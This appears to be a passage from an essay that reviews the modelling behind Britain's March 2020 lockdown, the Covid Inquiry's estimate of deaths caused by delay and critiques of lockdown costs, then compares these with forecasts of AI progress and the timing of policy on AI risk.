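For *Report 9*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) adapted a microsimulation they had already published, according to PreventionWeb's *Report 9*. A microsimulation is a program that follows a large number of imaginary people as they infect one another. The team's best-known estimate was that an epidemic nobody tried to stop would cause about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, as quoted in Links Medicus' *Impact of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions to Reduce COVID19 Mortality and Healthcare Demand* (2020). These figures did not include extra deaths from hospitals running out of room.

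CEBM's *Impact assessment of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality* (2020) lists the main assumptions in Report 9. Using data from Wuhan, Ferguson and colleagues assumed that each infected person would initially infect 2.4 others, and they tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. They also assumed that people with symptoms were 50% more infectious than people without. Knock, Whittles and colleagues later fitted a model to England's data in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (2021). Their best estimate was that each infected person initially infected 2.8 others, which is above the range Report 9 had tried, so the virus was probably spreading faster than the forecast assumed.

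The modellers also had to make assumptions about how dangerous the virus was, because nobody knew how many people had caught it, as Ian Hall, a professor of molecular medicine, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to MRC Centre for Global Infectious Disease Analysis Report 9*.

Other errors would have exaggerated the danger. The estimate of 510,000 deaths assumed that people would carry on as normal while hundreds of thousands died around them, which was never likely. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024) also criticises epidemic models for ignoring most of the differences between individuals. If the people who catch a virus most easily tend to catch it first, those who remain are harder to infect, and the epidemic slows sooner than a model that treats everyone as average would predict.

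### The code check that came after the decision

Imperial did not publish its code at first. When it released a tidied version that spring, programmers complained that the code was hard to read and test, and that two runs with the same settings could give different results. *AI 2027* was published with its code, so titotal could examine the code as soon as the story spread.

Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, then ran Imperial's program independently. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* quotes his certificate: "I was able to reproduce the results… from Report 9." His numbers differed slightly from the originals, partly because Imperial had switched to open population data and made the program give the same output every time. According to the University of Cambridge, Eglen did not review the epidemiology, so his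 check showed that the program produced the results Imperial had reported but did not test whether its assumptions were right.

Later that year, researchers in Edinburgh found that the model had forecast well, according to Imperial College London's *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections*. They also found that, without a vaccine, none of the milder strategies under discussion would have kept deaths below 200,000. They used Imperial's own code, so the study tested the model's forecasts but did not check them against a different model.

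Eglen finished his check more than two months after the lockdown began. With infections doubling twice a week, ministers could not have waited for it, whatever it found. But they had a faster way to see whether a fault in the code was likely to have produced the 510,000. In the simplest theory of epidemics, the share z of the population that eventually catches an unchecked virus satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

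where R is the number of people each case infects at the start. For R = 2.4, z is about 88%. Great Britain had about 65 million people, so a death rate of 1% gives

65 million × 0.88 × 0.01 = 572,000

This is close to Report 9's figure, and anyone who knew the theory could have worked it out in a few minutes. A paper that Channel 4 (2020) quotes also used simple models and found that an epidemic would quickly fill Britain's intensive care beds. The case for acting therefore did not depend on the code that people later criticised. The detailed simulation was more useful for comparing measures, where a quick calculation is not much help.

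### The Inquiry's findings on delay

In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), Hallett summed up the four UK governments' response as "too little, too late". She found that they should have locked down a week earlier, and that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if they had introduced the advisory measures sooner. She rejected the criticism that they were wrong to lock down on 23 March. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, she said they had no choice by then, but only because of their own earlier actions and failures to act.

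Some of the delay came from a lack of information. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* says that Britain had too few tests and too little surveillance for ministers to see how far the virus was spreading. It also blames misleading assurances from the health department and a general belief that the country was well prepared.

Forecasts had improved by the autumn of 2020 but the delays continued, which should concern planners who expect a better forecast to produce faster action. The government by then had far more testing, a working model of the epidemic and the experience of the spring. Hallett found that it still acted too late and too weakly in England, and that a short lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened or prevented the one that began on 5 November. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions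 but waited until 23 October to impose a two-week lockdown.

### How many deaths the week cost

The Inquiry's best-known estimate is that a lockdown on 16 March would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. It comes from Knock and colleagues, who fitted a model to data on deaths, hospital admissions, tests and antibodies, then reran it with different lockdown dates.

| Change to the first lockdown | Estimated effect on deaths | 95% range |
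|---|---|---|
| Start a week earlier | 23,000 fewer by 1 July | 10,200 to 32,700 fewer |
| Start a week later | 84,200 more by 1 July | 43,300 to 132,100 more |
| End two weeks earlier | 9,400 more by 2 December | 6,300 fewer to 26,800 more |
| End two weeks later | 8,300 fewer by 2 December | 1,100 to 14,100 fewer |

The ranges in the first two rows compare the model's results with its estimate of 48,600 actual deaths. On these figures, a second week of delay would have caused more than three times as many deaths as the first. A week at the start of the lockdown also mattered much more than two weeks at the end, when infections were no longer growing exponentially.

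*Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, a February 2026 letter from the Office for Statistics Regulation, made two objections to the Inquiry's summary. The summary had said that modelling "has established" the figure of 23,000 deaths, which made an uncertain estimate sound like a fact. It had also attributed all of those deaths to the date of the compulsory lockdown, although Ferguson had confirmed to the regulator that the model moved the voluntary measures a week earlier as well. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too strong, but replied that the finding about timing rested on all the evidence Hallett had heard and that it still stood.

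The second objection matters more for anyone using the number. The model's 23,000 is an estimate of the deaths caused by delaying the whole response by a week. It would not be the right estimate if the government had changed only the date of the legal order and kept the timing of the voluntary measures the same.

Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, object to the method. They argue that nobody can test the model's assumptions about how people would have reacted to earlier restrictions. They also find it odd that the Inquiry criticised ministers for mistaking scenarios for forecasts and then used a scenario to say what would have happened. Both points are fair, but Heneghan and Jefferson are wrong that the work was never published in a peer-reviewed journal. Knock and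 colleagues published it in *Science Translational Medicine* in 2021.

A more specific weakness is that the model's rate of transmission could change direction only on the dates of important policy changes. If people began to avoid one another on some other day, the model would tend to attribute the change to the nearest government measure. Knock and colleagues also warn that an earlier lockdown would have left fewer people immune, which could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had also moved its autumn measures forward. In that case, some of the 23,000 might have died later in the year.

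These objections cast much more doubt on the number than on the conclusion that delay led to more deaths. The separate model that moved all the measures a week earlier estimated 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June. The two estimates differ by half, but both show that earlier measures would have reduced deaths.

### What the lockdown cost

The Inquiry found that no government had properly examined what a lockdown would do to children, vulnerable people and the economy, or had a plan for ending it. Social Care Today quotes the Inquiry's conclusion that lockdown left "lasting scars", especially on children.

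Wood and colleagues try to put a price on the whole response. They subtract the recorded Covid deaths from the roughly half a million that Report 9 had predicted, which leaves about 300,000 lives saved at most. At ten years of life each, that is 3 million years. They put the extra borrowing and lost output at £1 trillion, so each year of life cost about

£1 trillion / 3 million = £333,000

The National Health Service normally pays up to £30,000 for each year of life that a new medicine adds. Wood and colleagues also fear that the economic damage will shorten lives. After the 2008 financial crisis, the gap in life expectancy between the richest tenth of areas and the rest grew by the equivalent of 9 to 12 million years of life across the population. That is at least three times what the Covid measures could have saved.

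The first calculation attributes the whole trillion to the government's measures, although Wood and colleagues accept that some of the harm would have happened under any response. People would have been unlikely to keep shopping and travelling as usual through an epidemic that killed half a million. The comparison with 2008 is more speculative, because it depends on the later shock doing similar damage to people's health. Still, both calculations are a reason to estimate the harm of a precaution as carefully as the harm it prevents, which British ministers did not do.

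They are a weaker reason for having waited. In the model that moved every measure forward by a week, England could also have spent 35 days in full lockdown instead of 69. If that is right, acting earlier would have reduced both the deaths and the damage from the lockdown.

Wood and colleagues doubt that a full lockdown was necessary. They point out that deaths had peaked by 10 April, whereas Johnson's staff had expected the peak between 15 and 20 April, based on a graph shown to him on 24 March. Since most people who died had caught the virus about three weeks before, infections may have stopped growing around 20 March, when the measures were still voluntary. Knock and colleagues disagree, and found that lockdown was by far the most effective measure.

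If Wood and colleagues are right, the voluntary measures alone could have stopped the first wave, and every day's delay in introducing them did harm. If Knock and colleagues are right, Britain needed the lockdown and should have had it sooner. Either way, the government should have acted earlier, and the dispute is about how drastic the action had to be.

Evidence from the autumn on lighter measures is mixed. The Inquiry credits Scotland's quick local restrictions with avoiding a nationwide lockdown there. Knock and colleagues estimate that in England, local restrictions and limits on social gatherings slowed the epidemic in most regions but did not stop it growing. Measures like these are worth trying early because that leaves time to add stronger ones if they fail.

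### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Epidemiologists know that infections grow exponentially because each infected person infects several others, and that the growth stops when each case leads to fewer than one more. By contrast, forecasters can't derive the doubling time of METR's time horizon from anything more basic, and they don't know what time horizon would make an AI dangerous.

British advisers could also learn from earlier outbreaks of the virus elsewhere. From late January, Chinese doctors published data on their patients, and an outbreak on a cruise ship, the *Diamond Princess*, helped show how the risk of death rose with age. Forecasters have no comparable earlier case to study for AI that can do most expert work.

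The speed of feedback differs just as much. Deaths peaked less than three weeks after the lockdown began, so the government soon knew that its plan was working and that the peak had come earlier than its graph showed. The AI Futures Project waited three months for a single test of its August model, and that test could not show whether the milestone would arrive when forecast.

Slower growth gives AI planners more time. At METR's estimate of 129 days per doubling, AI's time horizon takes about eight and a half months to double twice, while infections took a week. METR's twelve weeks of work on Anthropic were therefore equivalent to little more than two days in March 2020. But doubling infections roughly doubled deaths, and nobody has shown that harm from AI grows in proportion to its time horizon.

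Some of the extra time is lost because preparing for AI takes longer. A prime minister can order people to stay at home that evening, but hiring inspectors or negotiating a treaty takes years. British ministers could therefore have waited until mid-March and still saved many lives. A government that needs two years to prepare for powerful AI would have to decide at a stage more like January or February 2020, when Britain had few cases and most people thought the danger was remote.

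The two cases are most alike in the uncertainty about the remedy. The theory of epidemics was old, but nobody had tested a national lockdown. In an article on an earlier part of the Inquiry, UnHerd (2024) cites evidence from the former chancellor George Osborne that nobody had thought such a policy possible before China imposed one in 2020, so the Treasury had no reason to plan for it. Ministers could estimate the deaths from doing nothing far better than the harm from closing schools for months. Governments considering a long pause in AI development know equally little about its effects, and they know less about the danger than ministers knew about the virus.

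Britain's experience also can't show how often it is right to act on an early warning, because this warning was correct. The week's delay looks inexcusable partly because we now know what followed. Judging a general policy of acting early would require counting the warnings that turned out to be wrong and the harm done by acting on them.
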